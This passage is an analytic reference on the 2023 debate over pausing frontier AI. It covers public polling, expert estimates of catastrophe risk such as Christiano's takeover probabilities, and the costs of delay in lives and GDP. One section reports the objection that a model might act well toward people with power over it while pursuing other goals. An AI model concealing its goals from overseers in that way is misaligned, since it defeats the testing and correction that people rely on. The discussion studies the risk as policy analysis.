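Later that month, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). The question mentioned only "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added a short statement of the opposing view held by "other technology leaders". Elsey and Moss recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 2,444 of them after attention checks. Because such a panel does not mirror the population, they used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each demographic group and then weighted the groups by their real size. They estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent did not know.

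Rethink Priorities attributed the lower support to its framing. That may be part of the reason, but YouGov also presented the critics' case and still found 60 per cent support. Two other differences could have contributed. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, while YouGov's respondents had to lean one way or say they were unsure. The two organisations also used different panels, and nobody has separated the effects of framing, answer options and panel.

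The 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute's regular study of attitudes to AI, reused YouGov's original question. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results from 1,099 adults surveyed between May and July, with quotas to match the census. Support was back at 69 per cent. Respondents answered the question as part of a survey largely about the risks and safety of AI.

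| Poll (2023) | Sample | Arguments in the question | For | Against | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | For a pause only | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, bare | About 333 citizens | None | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, original | About 333 citizens | For a pause only | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, balanced | About 333 citizens | Both sides | 60% | 20% | 20% |
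| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults | Both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, May–July | 1,099 adults | For a pause only | 69% | 31% with unsure | (see left) |

In the polls for which the table gives both support and opposition, supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one. Among respondents who were neither unsure nor neutral, support ranges from 67 per cent in the Rethink Priorities poll to 84 per cent in YouGov's first poll (this reference's calculation). "Most Americans backed a six-month pause" is therefore a reasonable summary of spring 2023, but "seven in ten" is reasonable only when quoted with the question wording that produced it.

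### How far the wording can move the result

The polls in the table all ask about roughly the same policy. Opinion looks less settled when the policy or the answer options change. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) draws on some 28 surveys from that year and quotes several on pausing or slowing AI. When the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution, had YouGov ask about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", 49 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. A later YouGov question on a six-month pause got 80 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against. Those figures leave almost nobody unsure, so YouGov presumably offered no unsure option or excluded the people who chose it.

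The difference between a pause and a legally enforced one matters because no lab had paused voluntarily. By autumn, the policy still under discussion was an enforced pause, and public support for it was just short of a majority.

Offering a middle option changes the results even more. In August 2023, The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72 per cent of voters preferred slowing AI down. In a Public First poll that included the option of carrying on at about the same pace, 33 per cent wanted to slow down, 39 per cent wanted no change and 11 per cent wanted to speed up, according to AI Impacts. Many people who choose "slower" over "faster" seem to be content with the present pace when it is an option. A supporter of a pause could therefore quote the first poll, while a sceptic could quote a genuine poll from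 the same year in which half of respondents wanted AI development to continue at its current pace or faster.

The AIMS data include a test of the same problem. Of respondents with an opinion, 71 per cent agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, while 37 per cent agreed with a statement opposing it. Those shares add up to 108 per cent, so some people will agree with whichever statement they are shown. In the same survey, 34 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, although the term was not defined. Elsey and Moss warn that the subject is new to most respondents and that pollsters may be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked.

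Public attitudes to a pause vary less than public estimates of the danger. AI Impacts notes that the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent in one survey and 15 per cent in another. It considers 15 per cent far too high to be what people really think, because they rank several other threats above AI. Questions about policy are therefore a better guide to public opinion than questions about the probability of extinction.

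In October 2025, FLI published polling alongside a new open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) reports that the public generally agreed with the statement. This is the nearest successor to the 2023 polls, but the proposed ban is much stricter than the pause because it has no end date, and narrower because it concerns a technology that does not yet exist. FLI also had a stake in the answer, as the AI Policy Institute had in 2023. The result is consistent with continued public caution, but because the poll asked about a different policy, it does not show whether support for a six-month pause on existing lines of development has risen or fallen.

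### Using the figures in an argument

The researchers' 10 per cent is the overall probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The case for a pause depends on how many percentage points a pause would take off that probability. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can't claim that a pause removes more than 10 points, but could think that it removes five, a hundredth of one, or none. A researcher who gives 10 per cent may well oppose a pause if they believe that safety work needs more advanced models to experiment on, and one who gives 2 per cent may support it if they think that six months would be well spent.

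None of the survey results that AI Impacts published in 2022 concern a pause. The closest is that 69 per cent of respondents, up from 49 per cent in 2016, wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which both sides of the Forum debate could accept.

The survey has some bearing on pass-through, the months of delay gained per month of pause. AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with fewer resources. The median respondent thought that half as much researcher effort would have meant 25 per cent less progress. For a separate question, in which computing costs had fallen by a factor of five instead of 20, the median answer was 60 per cent less progress. On these estimates, limiting hardware slows the field more than limiting researcher effort, which supports FLI's choice to restrict training compute. But these are guesses about a past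 decade of gradual progress, and a six-month halt to the largest training runs is a very different intervention. The estimates also concern only how much later advanced AI would arrive, not how much safer it would be.

Public support affects whether a government can start and sustain a pause, and the polls are moderately encouraging for supporters. Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every demographic group they examined, and no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. Opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women. But the support was shallow. In the same poll, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, 48 per cent expected it to do more good than harm against 31 per cent who expected the reverse, and only 4 per cent picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. Fewer than 1 per cent of Americans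 named AI as the country's most important problem, and politicians have little to fear from voters who support a policy in a poll but vote on other issues.

In the inequality from the opening section, public support mainly affects *m*, how long a government could sustain a pause. Risk reduction per month (*r*) and cost per month (*c*) are the same whether 49 or 80 per cent of the public are in favour.

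## How much catastrophic risk a pause would remove

In 2023 many people said how dangerous they thought AI was, but hardly anyone estimated *r*, the number of percentage points by which each month of delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe.

### Lengths without reductions

Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, argued for a global stop to frontier AI. He thought it would take researchers at least five years to come close to running out of useful safety research, but he did not estimate how much those five years would lower the risk. Yudkowsky guessed thirty years or more, also without estimating the reduction in risk. Alexander estimated neither the years nor the reduction, but wrote in *Pause For Thought* that short, carefully tailored pauses could improve the chance of AI going well "by a lot".

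One calculation from the debate does relate the length of a delay to a reduction in risk. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work from two decades earlier on the ethics of delaying technology. Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's whole future, by one percentage point. At that rate, a six-month delay would have to lower the risk by only one twenty-millionth of a point (this reference's calculation). The calculation shows how small a reduction would justify a delay for someone who values future people as much as present ones, but it doesn't show whether a pause would achieve that reduction.

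The closest thing to an estimate came from a commenter on Barnett's post, who thought a decades-long pause would be a good bet if it gave even "a 20% chance of being 80% sure of AI safety". The commenter meant this as a low bar, not a forecast.

The amount of risk a pause would remove is harder to estimate than the risk itself, because it is the difference between the risk with a pause and the risk without one. For a six-month pause, that difference is probably much smaller than the error in either estimate. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 10 or 30 per cent has little hope of telling whether a pause would lower it from 20 to 19.5 per cent. This may be why people gave figures for the risk but argued about the pause without them.

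### The levels people gave instead

Yudkowsky was the most pessimistic of the well-known participants. He wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. His contemporaries put his estimate above 90 per cent. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He expected AGI within five years, by October 2028.

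Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on language model alignment (the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), gave several estimates of the risk from AI in spring 2023. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he spoke of something closer to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. A figure of 10 to 20 per cent was also attributed to him. Both are compatible with the breakdown he published in April, because they are answers to different questions.

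According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 points for AI that humans build and 7 for still smarter AI that those systems build later. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20 per cent, with 11 points for deaths in a takeover and 9 for other causes, such as a more destructive war. Most people therefore survive in half of his takeover scenarios. His broadest category was humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future within those ten years. The same source gives this as 46 per cent, the sum of the 22 for takeover, the 9 for mass deaths from other causes and a further 15 for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

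The sums are right, but the takeovers by later generations of AI could happen "some day further down the line", so they belong in a ten-year total only if the decisive mistake comes within the ten years. If catastrophe means extinction or permanent loss of control, as it mostly did in this debate, Christiano's figure is between 22 and 31 per cent, depending on how often deaths without a takeover would amount to extinction.

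| Person | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Everyone dies | None stated, once superhuman AI exists | Over 90% |
| Colbourn | Doom, chiefly extinction | None stated, once AGI exists | About 90% |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years from AI that makes human labour obsolete | 46% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | No limit | 22% |
| Christiano | Most humans die | Ten years from AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
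| Alexander | AI destroys the world | None stated | About 20% |
| Matthew Barnett | AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone | None stated | Below 10% |

The low figure in the table comes from Barnett, who opposed a long pause. He gave it in a June 2023 comment under *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (2023), and added that it would be higher if doom meant extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. His single-digit estimate is therefore much closer to Christiano's 46 per cent than it looks. The gap is partly a disagreement about AI, but Barnett was also describing one scenario, while Christiano's figure covered every way of ruining the future. Aaronson's 2 per cent was lower than Barnett's figure, and the medians in the AI Impacts surveys were 5 to 10 per cent.

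### From a level to a reduction

A forecaster who sees less risk of catastrophe can still expect a pause to remove more of it. In an invented example, one forecaster puts the risk at 80 per cent and believes that making AI safe will take decades of basic research, so she expects a six-month pause to lower the risk only to 79.9 per cent. Another puts the risk at 4 per cent, but thinks most of it comes from developers releasing models before anyone has worked out how to test them. He believes six months would be enough to devise the tests, and expects the pause to lower the risk to 3 per cent. His expected reduction is one percentage point, ten times hers.

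Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied under Colbourn's post that he put the probability of doom at around 80 per cent but found global stops and pauses "basically unworkable". He wanted governments to enforce responsible scaling policies, under which a developer may not train a stronger model until its current one has passed set safety tests. He was confident that developers could scale up at least another 100-fold before the world was in danger, and saw little reason to stop the current generation of models or even the next.

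Colbourn replied that a factor of 100 would take only a couple of years. This matches his own estimate that effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, grows by a factor of 10.5 each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost exactly two years. The two men agreed on the danger and roughly on the speed, but disagreed about what governments would accept and whether stopping during the comparatively safe period would achieve anything.

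The initial level of risk matters if a pause removes a fixed share of it. A pause that removed one hundredth of the risk would lower it by 0.9 percentage points for someone who puts it at 90 per cent, and by 0.05 points for someone who puts it at 5 per cent. Colbourn, however, relied on the level alone when he wrote that even a 10 per cent risk means about a billion lives lost in expectation. That figure is slightly high, since 10 per cent of eight billion people is 800 million. More importantly, it measures the expected deaths from the risk, not how many of them a pause would prevent. A pause that lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent would save 8 million lives in expectation.

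In June 2024 Lukas Gloor, a regular contributor to the EA Forum, used the same distinction against the sceptics. He argued in *AI pause can be the best course of action* that the case for a pause depends on whether it would lower the risk, whatever the starting level. Some sceptics thought that such an extreme measure could make sense only if AI was more likely than not to end in ruin. Gloor's own estimate was 70 per cent, but he thought a pause would "clearly be good" even if the risk were only 5 per cent, provided there was a robust argument that pausing for five years would reduce it to 4 per cent. He thought so even though some people whom advanced AI could have saved would die during those years.

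Gloor's argument is valid, and it shows that the risk need not exceed 50 per cent to justify a pause. But he assumed that a five-year pause would reduce the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, and people disagree about that reduction. It amounts to a fifth of the total risk, or about 0.017 percentage points per month. Critics could accept every step of the argument and still expect the pause to leave the risk at 5 per cent or raise it to 6. Gloor thought side effects were well worth discussing, provided that critics considered the best pause campaigners could realistically get, not one designed without regard to side effects.

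What counts as "clearly" also depends on values. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is an enormous gain to anyone who counts future generations in full, as Bostrom's exchange rate does, and a more modest one to anyone who counts only people now alive. People still disagree about whom to count. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a later analysis of how long to wait, one commenter defended focusing on present people because virtually all politics does, and another said that starting point was about as useful as a sociopath's.

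Commenters raised two other objections to Gloor. One thought that 5 per cent was already higher than many sceptics' estimates of the risk. Gloor replied that he was addressing only people who would accept that figure. Another imagined large campaigns against GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 that each fail, with nothing terrible happening afterwards. By the time a dangerous model appeared, the idea of a pause would be ridiculed. This commenter would not have supported the pause movement yet, even at a 5 per cent risk. The objection adds a side effect to *h* in the inequality, since an early attempt uses up some of the credibility that a later, more valuable pause would need.

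### Alexander's comparison with a world without AI

Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers. Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at 20 per cent, also estimated the risk of never building advanced AI in *Pause For Thought*. He saw a chance of 50 per cent or more that, without it, people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years, by which he meant economic and political decay. He thought engineered pathogens were the most likely cause of death.

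He was right not to draw a conclusion from the 20% risk of building AI being smaller than the 50% risk of never building it. A pause only delays AI, so the relevant quantity is how much of the 50% risk falls within the extra months.

As a first approximation, the 50 per cent risk can be spread over the century at a constant yearly rate. The chance of getting through each six-month period is then 0.5 to the power of 1/200, or 99.65 per cent, so a six-month delay adds about 0.35 percentage points of risk. To break even, the delay would have to lower Alexander's 20 per cent by the same 0.35 points, which is less than a fiftieth of the 20 per cent.

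This rate is too high for the near term. Alexander expected these problems to take a few generations to reach crisis level, and he expected technology to change the situation before then, so most of his 50 per cent falls later in the century. His figure also includes civilisational decline, which, unlike extinction, leaves room for recovery. However, he said 50 per cent "or more", and a total of 60 per cent would raise the six-month figure to 0.46 per cent.

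To see how much the timing matters, suppose instead that the yearly danger starts at zero in 2023 and rises steadily, still adding up to 50 per cent over the century. A delay exposes people to the danger of the years in which AI would otherwise already exist. Alexander used an online forecasting tool, which predicted transformative AI for 2040. When he changed its settings to severely limit everybody's computing power, he could not push the date beyond 2070. The table uses those dates, and all of its figures are this reference's own.

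| Delay from 2040 | Added risk, constant rate | Added risk, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.35 points | 0.12 points |
| Five years | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Thirty years | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |

On either assumption, a short delay adds little risk, and a reduction in AI risk "by a lot", as Alexander puts it, would be many times larger. A thirty-year delay would be worth having only if it cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to about 1.5 per cent at the constant rate, or to about 9 per cent at the rising rate. Alexander's numbers thus support his preference for short pauses over a total stop. Gloor's example also depends heavily on what else might go wrong. For someone who shares Alexander's pessimism about a world without AI, five years of delay adds more risk than the one percentage point it removes, even at the rising rate. The table does not apply for someone who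 expects no such decline.

### What a 20 per cent chance of being 80 per cent sure is worth

The commenter under Barnett's post left out the risk without a pause. Take it to be 50 per cent. If the pause works, people become 80 per cent sure that AI is safe, which leaves a risk of 20 per cent, a fall of 30 points. The pause has a 20 per cent chance of working, and a fifth of 30 is 6. The expected risk falls from 50 per cent to 44. (This is again the reference's own calculation.)

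Six points is a large benefit, but it depends heavily on the starting level. The same pause would be worth 14 points to Colbourn, who puts the risk at 90 per cent, and nothing to Alexander, who puts it at 20 per cent and so is already 80 per cent sure of safety. Barnett started out more confident than that, so success on these terms would make him less sure of safety. The commenter meant the phrase as an undemanding test, but a pause that met it would lower the risk only for people who start above 20 per cent.

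The calculation also assumes that a failed pause does no harm, so the risk stays at 50 per cent in the other four cases out of five. If failure instead raised the risk by 7.5 points, for instance through an overhang or the rise of less careful developers, the expected benefit would vanish. The length of the pause is given only as "decades". If that means thirty years, the 6-point reduction averages 0.017 points a month, which is by coincidence the same rate as in Gloor's example and well below what Alexander's other dangers would add in the same period. The commenter's remark is still the best available for 2023, but it lacks a baseline, a precise length, an outcome for failure and any downside of delay.

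### Whether safety research advances during a pause

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, disputed that *r* was positive at all. She argued that engineers make any complex system safe by repeatedly testing it and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would disrupt this process, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also thought safety and capabilities research were so intertwined that safety research might not do well while capabilities research was paused.

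As evidence, she cited what she called the last "pause", the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Safety researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they theorised, debated and ran an occasional toy experiment. She thought they achieved very little, and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas that still confuse the field. She expected another period of little progress in safety research if governments imposed a pause.

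The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers had no capable language model before 2020, whereas during a pause they would have kept GPT-4 and all less capable models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* in October 2023 that they could already learn "a huge amount" from such systems. He also found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model would be capable of catastrophic harm, so training one to study it could be dangerous. Colbourn thought there was enough work for hundreds of doctorates on the models of the day, including research into what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. The handful of safety researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, though he knew this was weak evidence and wished for a proper survey.

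Colbourn added that the need for stronger models was suspiciously convenient for companies that make money by building them. That is a reason to check the claim, but it does not refute it. Aaron Scher, replying to a reader who raised the matter under his own contribution to the Forum debate, cited Anthropic's statement of its views on safety as one of the better defences. He set out its three reasons: many safety problems arise only in powerful systems, many safety methods work only with large models, and researchers need to learn how both the problems and the remedies change as models grow. However much research on GPT-4 remains to be done, it can't answer the first or last of these points, because studying one model can't reveal a fault that appears only in a stronger one.

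Both sides can be right, depending on how long the pause lasts. Researchers seem unlikely to run out of things to study in the first six months, so Karnofsky and Colbourn have the stronger argument for that period. Belrose's winter is much more plausible after ten years without a model more powerful than GPT-4. Barnett likewise expected the benefits of a pause to diminish as it grew longer. On this view, *r* is positive at first, then falls, and may end up near zero. Belrose's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the long pauses that most participants wanted than to the six months in the letter.

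*Pause For Thought* reports a different objection to her confidence that GPT-4 was already well aligned. Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others replied that a model might behave well towards people who have power over it while having other goals. If so, trial and correction could leave failures in place, because it can fix only those that someone notices. Stronger models would allow more experiments, but they might also be better at concealing what the experiments are meant to find. Alexander judged the question unresolved. It affects *r* because it determines whether research on a capable, cooperative model is evidence about the model's safety or only about its outward behaviour.

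### Whether later is safer

Even if safety research advances during a pause, the world into which AI arrives may get worse. Scher's post for the Forum debate, indexed on the EA Forum under 23 September 2023, was titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a parallel argument and lists what might deteriorate. As barriers to entry fall, more labs catch up and others split off from existing ones. The leading labs were all Western, and coordination with Chinese labs would probably be harder. Most of the leading labs also acknowledged the risk from AI and supported safety work, which future competitors might not. Frontier models still took so much computing power to build that it was obvious who was building them.

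These are good reasons to doubt that delay helps by itself, but they apply most strongly to a delay that does not restrict chip production or outsiders. A worldwide pause with control over large computing clusters would hold back newcomers too, for as long as governments could enforce it. A six-month pause might therefore lower or raise the risk depending on its rules, and an estimate of *r* means little unless those rules are specified.

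Scher later favoured a much stronger measure. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. The co-author is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett of the Forum debate. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, they consider the Halt, together with an "off switch" (the legal and technical means of stopping on demand), the best of the four strategies they compare. This may be consistent with Scher's earlier position, since in the 2023 title Scher claimed only that the benefit of delay was not obvious, and a global halt with monitoring addresses several of the worries about who would catch up.

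In 2026, one supporter of a pause conceded that people might have looked back on a 2023 pause as pointless, but thought they would be unlikely to conclude the same about a pause that began in 2026.

### Six months out of several decades

Barnett and Scher wrote that reaching the necessary understanding could take "decades of dedicated research", which is close to Yudkowsky's 2023 estimate. Matthew Barnett, who opposed the pause, said something similar. If governments required companies to prove that their systems were safe, he did not expect anyone to meet the standard in six months, and doubted that anyone could in decades. People on both sides thus arrived at similar timescales, but supporters inferred that the pause must be very long, while opponents inferred that governments should not start one on those terms.

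If the work takes thirty years, the value of the first six months depends on how the risk falls along the way. Suppose it falls evenly from Yudkowsky's 90 per cent to zero. Thirty years contain sixty half-years, so each removes 1.5 points, which is a great deal. With the pass-through of zero to a quarter estimated earlier for the letter's pause, the benefit shrinks to at most 0.4 points. But if partial understanding is no protection and the risk falls only when the work is complete, the first six months remove nothing unless the remaining twenty-nine and a half years follow. (The figures are this reference's own, as are those in the next paragraph.)

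Colbourn named four separate problems: giving an AI system the right goal, making sure that it adopts that goal, preventing human misuse, and preventing conflict among many AI systems and their owners. In his argument, failure on any one would be enough for doom. If the four are independent and equally hard, and together produce his 90 per cent estimate of the risk, each has a 56 per cent chance of being solved in time. If a pause allowed researchers to solve one of them completely, the risk would fall from 90 per cent to 82. Solving a second would reduce it to 68, a third to 44, and the fourth to zero, so each solution would remove more risk than the one before.

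If several things must all go right to avoid catastrophe, fixing one of them barely helps, and each further fix helps more. This is the opposite of the diminishing returns Matthew Barnett expected, and it would explain why pessimists have so little interest in short pauses. An optimist who sees a single weak point would expect the first fix to remove most of the risk. No direct evidence supports either pattern, and the choice between them affects the value of a six-month pause more than the choice between a risk level of 20 per cent and one of 90 per cent.

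Holly Elmore raised a benefit that *r* leaves out. In her email to Alexander she gave three reasons for a long pause: safety research might succeed, governments might put effective regulation in place, or, if alignment turns out to be impossible, people would at least not die in the meantime. The last reason doesn't depend on any progress during the pause. For someone who is 90 per cent certain that AGI would kill everyone as soon as it arrived, a six-month delay adds an average of 5.4 months to every life, even if the danger afterwards is the same. In the inequality this lowers *c*, the harm from each month's delay, and for a sufficiently pessimistic person makes it negative.

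## What delay would cost in lives and prosperity

Advanced AI might cure diseases, slow ageing and make people much richer, so unless it is almost certain to kill everyone, people lose something by waiting for it. Opponents of a pause in 2023 often argued that people would die because of the delay, but the versions of this argument that drew the most attention did not estimate how many.

### Deaths while medicine waits

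In his post for the Forum debate, Barnett wrote that AI could speed up cures for ageing and disease and make people richer, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. He counted the loss of these benefits among the harms of an indefinite pause but gave no figure for deaths. He was "quite uncertain" about a brief pause.

A commenter under his post estimated that a world free of ageing and death might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligent AI, and more than 1,000 years away if governments paused AI. The commenter argued that medicine was making almost no progress on ageing, and that some treatments, such as replacing a whole body through a series of transplants, might be too dangerous for human surgeons ever to attempt. But the gap of 900 years or more is the difference between having superintelligence and going without it, and a six-month pause would add at most half a year to the wait.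 The people who died in that half-year would mostly be young adults today or, if the cure took 100 years, people not yet born.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was blunter in his October 2023 manifesto. Fortune (2023) quoted his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing preventable deaths in this way is "a form of murder". The next day, another Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end.

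FLI's threshold would not have stopped programs that predict how proteins fold, because they take far less computation to train than GPT-4. But Henry Kautz, commenting under Aaronson's reply to the letter, doubted that governments would be so precise. He expected language models to matter most in fields such as science, engineering and medicine, and thought a government moratorium would lead to years of "crushing defunding" of AI research in general. If he was right, a pause could have delayed medical AI even though FLI had not asked for that.

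The missing death toll can be estimated from Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Rounding down to 60 million gives 30 million deaths in six months, which is 0.375 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, and a six-month pause would delay it by the full six months, the pause would result in 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the pause would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.375 percentage points (this reference's calculation, as are the others in this discussion of deaths). In the inequality from the opening section, *c*, the cost per month of delay, would then be 0.0625 points.

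No AI will prevent every death on the day it arrives, but a delay could lose just as many lives if progress is gradual. If the number of deaths prevented climbed from zero to 60 million a year over two decades, a six-month delay would shift the whole climb by six months and still lose 30 million lives, spread over twenty years instead of all at once. The total depends on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent, and would fall to 3 million if AI could prevent only a tenth of them.

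The loss from a pause also depends on pass-through, the share of the pause that becomes delay in advanced AI. For the letter's pause, that share was probably between zero and a quarter. At a quarter, a six-month pause would delay advanced AI by a month and a half.

| Share of deaths AI would eventually prevent | Actual delay | Lives lost | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 30 million | 0.375 points |
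| All | 1.5 months | 7.5 million | 0.094 points |
| One tenth | 6 months | 3 million | 0.038 points |
| One tenth | 1.5 months | 750,000 | 0.009 points |
| Any | None | None | None |

Low pass-through helps supporters of a pause less than the table suggests, because a shorter delay means fewer deaths but also less time for safety research. For each month of actual delay, supporters still have to show that risk falls by 0.0625 percentage points if AI would prevent all deaths, or by 0.006 points if it would prevent a tenth of them.

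These rates are high enough to change whether some of the proposed pauses seem worthwhile. Gloor's example was a five-year pause that cut the risk from 5 to 4 per cent. This would save 80 million lives in expectation, but if AI could prevent every death, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the pause would save lives on balance only if AI would prevent fewer than about 27 per cent of deaths. Gloor thought the pause was clearly worthwhile, so he must have expected less from AI medicine or given weight to future generations.

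The death toll also depends on AI going well. The number of lives lost to delay should be multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe follows, because a patient cured by AI gains very little if AI kills everyone soon afterwards. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, as Alexander did, would count 24 million lives instead of 30 million and break even at 0.3 percentage points. At a risk of 90 per cent, the toll is 3 million and the break-even is 0.04 points. Pessimists can therefore dismiss most of Andreessen's argument while accepting his claims about medicine.

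Counting lives also treats the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child as equal losses. That is reasonable if AI halts ageing, since both would then have had about the same time left to live. Bostrom calculates that people who permanently kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live another 1,400 years on average. If AI cures diseases but doesn't affect ageing, most of the people it saves will be old. If they gain ten years each, the average person alive would lose about four times as much to extinction, roughly 40 years, and the break-even falls from 0.375 percentage points to 0.09.

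### What six months would have done to GDP

In the week the letter made the news, Goldman Sachs forecast an economic gain from generative AI that its *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* puts at almost $7 trillion over ten years. The bank's economists expected annual US productivity growth to rise by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade. That growth had averaged 1.3 percent in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*, so the rate would more than double.

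According to The National's *AI may affect 300 million jobs but will boost global economy* (2023), Goldman expected AI to add 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth worldwide. Over ten years that compounds to 15 per cent, about twice the headline figure of 7 per cent. The National also reports that the bank expected the effect to come later in emerging economies, which may explain some of the gap.

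If a six-month pause delayed the whole path to the 7 per cent gain by six months, the same reasoning as for deaths would put the loss at half a year of the eventual gain, or 3.5 per cent of one year's world GDP. That is about $3.5 trillion, equivalent to output being roughly 0.35 per cent lower in each of the ten years (this reference's calculation).

Comparing that sum with a risk of extinction requires a price for a year of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Chad Jones used a standard value of about $250,000 for a year of an average American's life, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. At this price, 3.5 per cent of a year's income is worth about two days of life. For a person with 40 years left, losing two days is as bad as a 0.015-percentage-point increase in the chance of dying now (again this reference's calculation, which applies the American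 ratio to the whole world). The break-even risk for money is thus about a twenty-fifth of the break-even risk for lives if AI could prevent every death. For anyone who expects AI to defeat ageing, Goldman's trillions therefore matter little compared with the lives lost to delay.

Even the 3.5 per cent figure holds only if the pause would have delayed the entire gain, and the letter would not have affected most of it. The National reported that Goldman's ten years begin only once at least half of the world's companies use AI. The bank based its forecast on AI's ability to produce content that people cannot distinguish from human work and to break down communication barriers. GPT-4 could already do a good deal of this, and FLI wanted to leave it on the market. One commenter under Aaronson's post, who claimed to be ten times more productive with GPT-4, objected to shutting it down, which the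 letter had not proposed.

If a tenth of Goldman's gain depended on models more powerful than GPT-4 arriving on time, and the pause delayed them by a month and a half, the loss would be about 0.09 per cent of one year's GDP, or just under $90 billion. The tenth is a guess, but businesses presumably adopt AI faster when the models are better, so the true share was above zero and would grow with the length of the pause.

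Goldman's own later work supports the view that adoption was the bottleneck. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, published a year after the forecast, the economist Joseph Briggs said he did not expect a big effect on productivity until more companies used AI in their regular work, although investment had boomed. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the first measurable effect on US output in 2027 and the boost to growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. Companies that had not yet found a use for GPT-4 would have lost little by waiting for GPT-5.

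Barnett had a much larger gain than 7 per cent in mind. If AI made people hundreds of times richer, a six-month delay would cost far more than $3.5 trillion. But a later doubling of income is presumably worth less to a person than the first, and there is no agreement on how much less. Such disagreements about values, more than disagreements about forecasts, explain why some people in 2023 thought a six-month delay monstrous while others thought it trivial.

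### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom wrote in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, the most extreme valuation anyone cited in the debate. He accepted that delaying technology does great harm, especially to people alive now. But he argued that for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of who enjoys it, even the slightest increase in the chance that humanity settles the reachable galaxies outweighs that harm.

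The figure of 10 million years comes from the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years. If the future is a billion years long and every year of it is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of its value. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains the same amount. The result depends on the length of the future but not on the number of future people, which cancels out.

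Barnett found four assumptions behind this.

1. Value is proportional to resources, so two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one.
2. Existing people are replaceable. If everyone alive died painlessly and an equally good civilisation took over, nothing would be lost.
3. A delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation is by our lights.
4. Well-being in the distant future counts as much as well-being today, with a discount rate of about zero.

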